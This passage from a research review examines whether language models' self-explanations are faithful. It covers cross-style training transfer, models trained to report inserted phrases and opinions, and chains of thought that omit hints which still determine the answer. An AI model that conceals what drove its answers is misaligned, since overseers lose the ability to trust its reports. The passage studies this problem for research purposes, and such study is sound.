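They also doubt that a self-explanation can be faithful at all, because a language model generates it without access to information about how it made the prediction. The comparison with borrowed explanations counts against the strongest version of this claim. So does an experiment in which Cheah and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models to report whether an inserted phrase had changed their own decisions. Training raised the correlation between the models' answers and the truth from near zero to over 0.66. But an outside model might have learned to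 predict the same changes, so the improvement could reflect knowledge of the models' behaviour rather than of their internal process.

Mayne and colleagues' method is the best reply to the argument about testing. It doesn't delete words, it takes its inputs from real records instead of the model's own edits, and it can estimate how much of the error comes from randomness. Sensitivity to small changes in wording makes predictions harder both with and without the explanation, so it mainly limits how much the explanation can improve them. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't answer this reply, because they set simulatability aside in a footnote, where they call it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

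The reply covers only part of what people use language models for. The main results are for questions with two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem. For data that aren't in tables, they suggest having a language model write the altered inputs, but the objection to synthetic text would then apply again.

Unstable answers are also a reason to test more carefully, by repeating and rewording each question. If a comma can change a diagnosis, an explanation that mentions only symptoms is incomplete. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people act, and suggest treating them as arguments for a person to assess. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness.

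### Training in one style and testing in another

If faithfulness is a single ability, training a model to give more faithful explanations in one style should also make its explanations in other styles more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* tested this with two older models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B, and three styles of explanation: naming the most important word, blanking it out, or changing one word to flip the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the input accordingly changed the model's answer.

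The researchers found the most influential word by masking each word in turn, and used it to build training examples in all three styles. On short social-media posts, training raised the 13B model's score from 0.140 to 0.255 for naming, from 0.110 to 0.204 for blanking out, and from 0.303 to 0.595 for changing a word. Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. Training in one style also improved others. For example, a model trained only to name words became better at blanking them out and changing them.

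All three styles depend on finding one influential word, use training examples from the same masking procedure, and are tested by whether an edit changes the answer. The result suggests that a model can learn to identify an important word and use that knowledge in several formats. It does not extend to chains of thought, which the study left out because each step has to influence both the later steps and the answer.

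Cheah and colleagues found less transfer. Their models had learned to detect which phrases changed their decisions, but still failed to mention those phrases when asked to explain those decisions. A second kind of training, which rewarded a model for mentioning a phrase if and only if it had changed the answer, improved the explanations. The correlation between a phrase's influence on the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a dataset the models had not trained on.

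That improvement mostly did not carry over to a different kind of influence. After training on randomly inserted words, Llama 3.1 8B became slightly better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion. Training on opinions did not make it better at reporting the influence of random words, and Qwen3 8B showed no transfer in either direction. The researchers cannot yet explain the difference. A model that passes a test with inserted words could therefore still fail to report the influence of the nurse's remark.

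Some evidence also links mention and dependence. Jia and colleagues trained models in a way that strengthened the route from the prompt to the answer through the chain of thought and weakened the direct route. The models' use of hints and other shortcuts became more visible in their chains, even though the training did not reward disclosure. The two properties can apparently improve together, but some chains omit a hint and still determine the answer, so dependence does not guarantee mention.

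Transfer is only indirect evidence about the definition, because a model could need separate training to report inserted words and to report opinions even if one definition of faithfulness covered both. A more direct test would score the same explanations for mention, dependence and prediction and measure how often the results agree. None of these studies did this.
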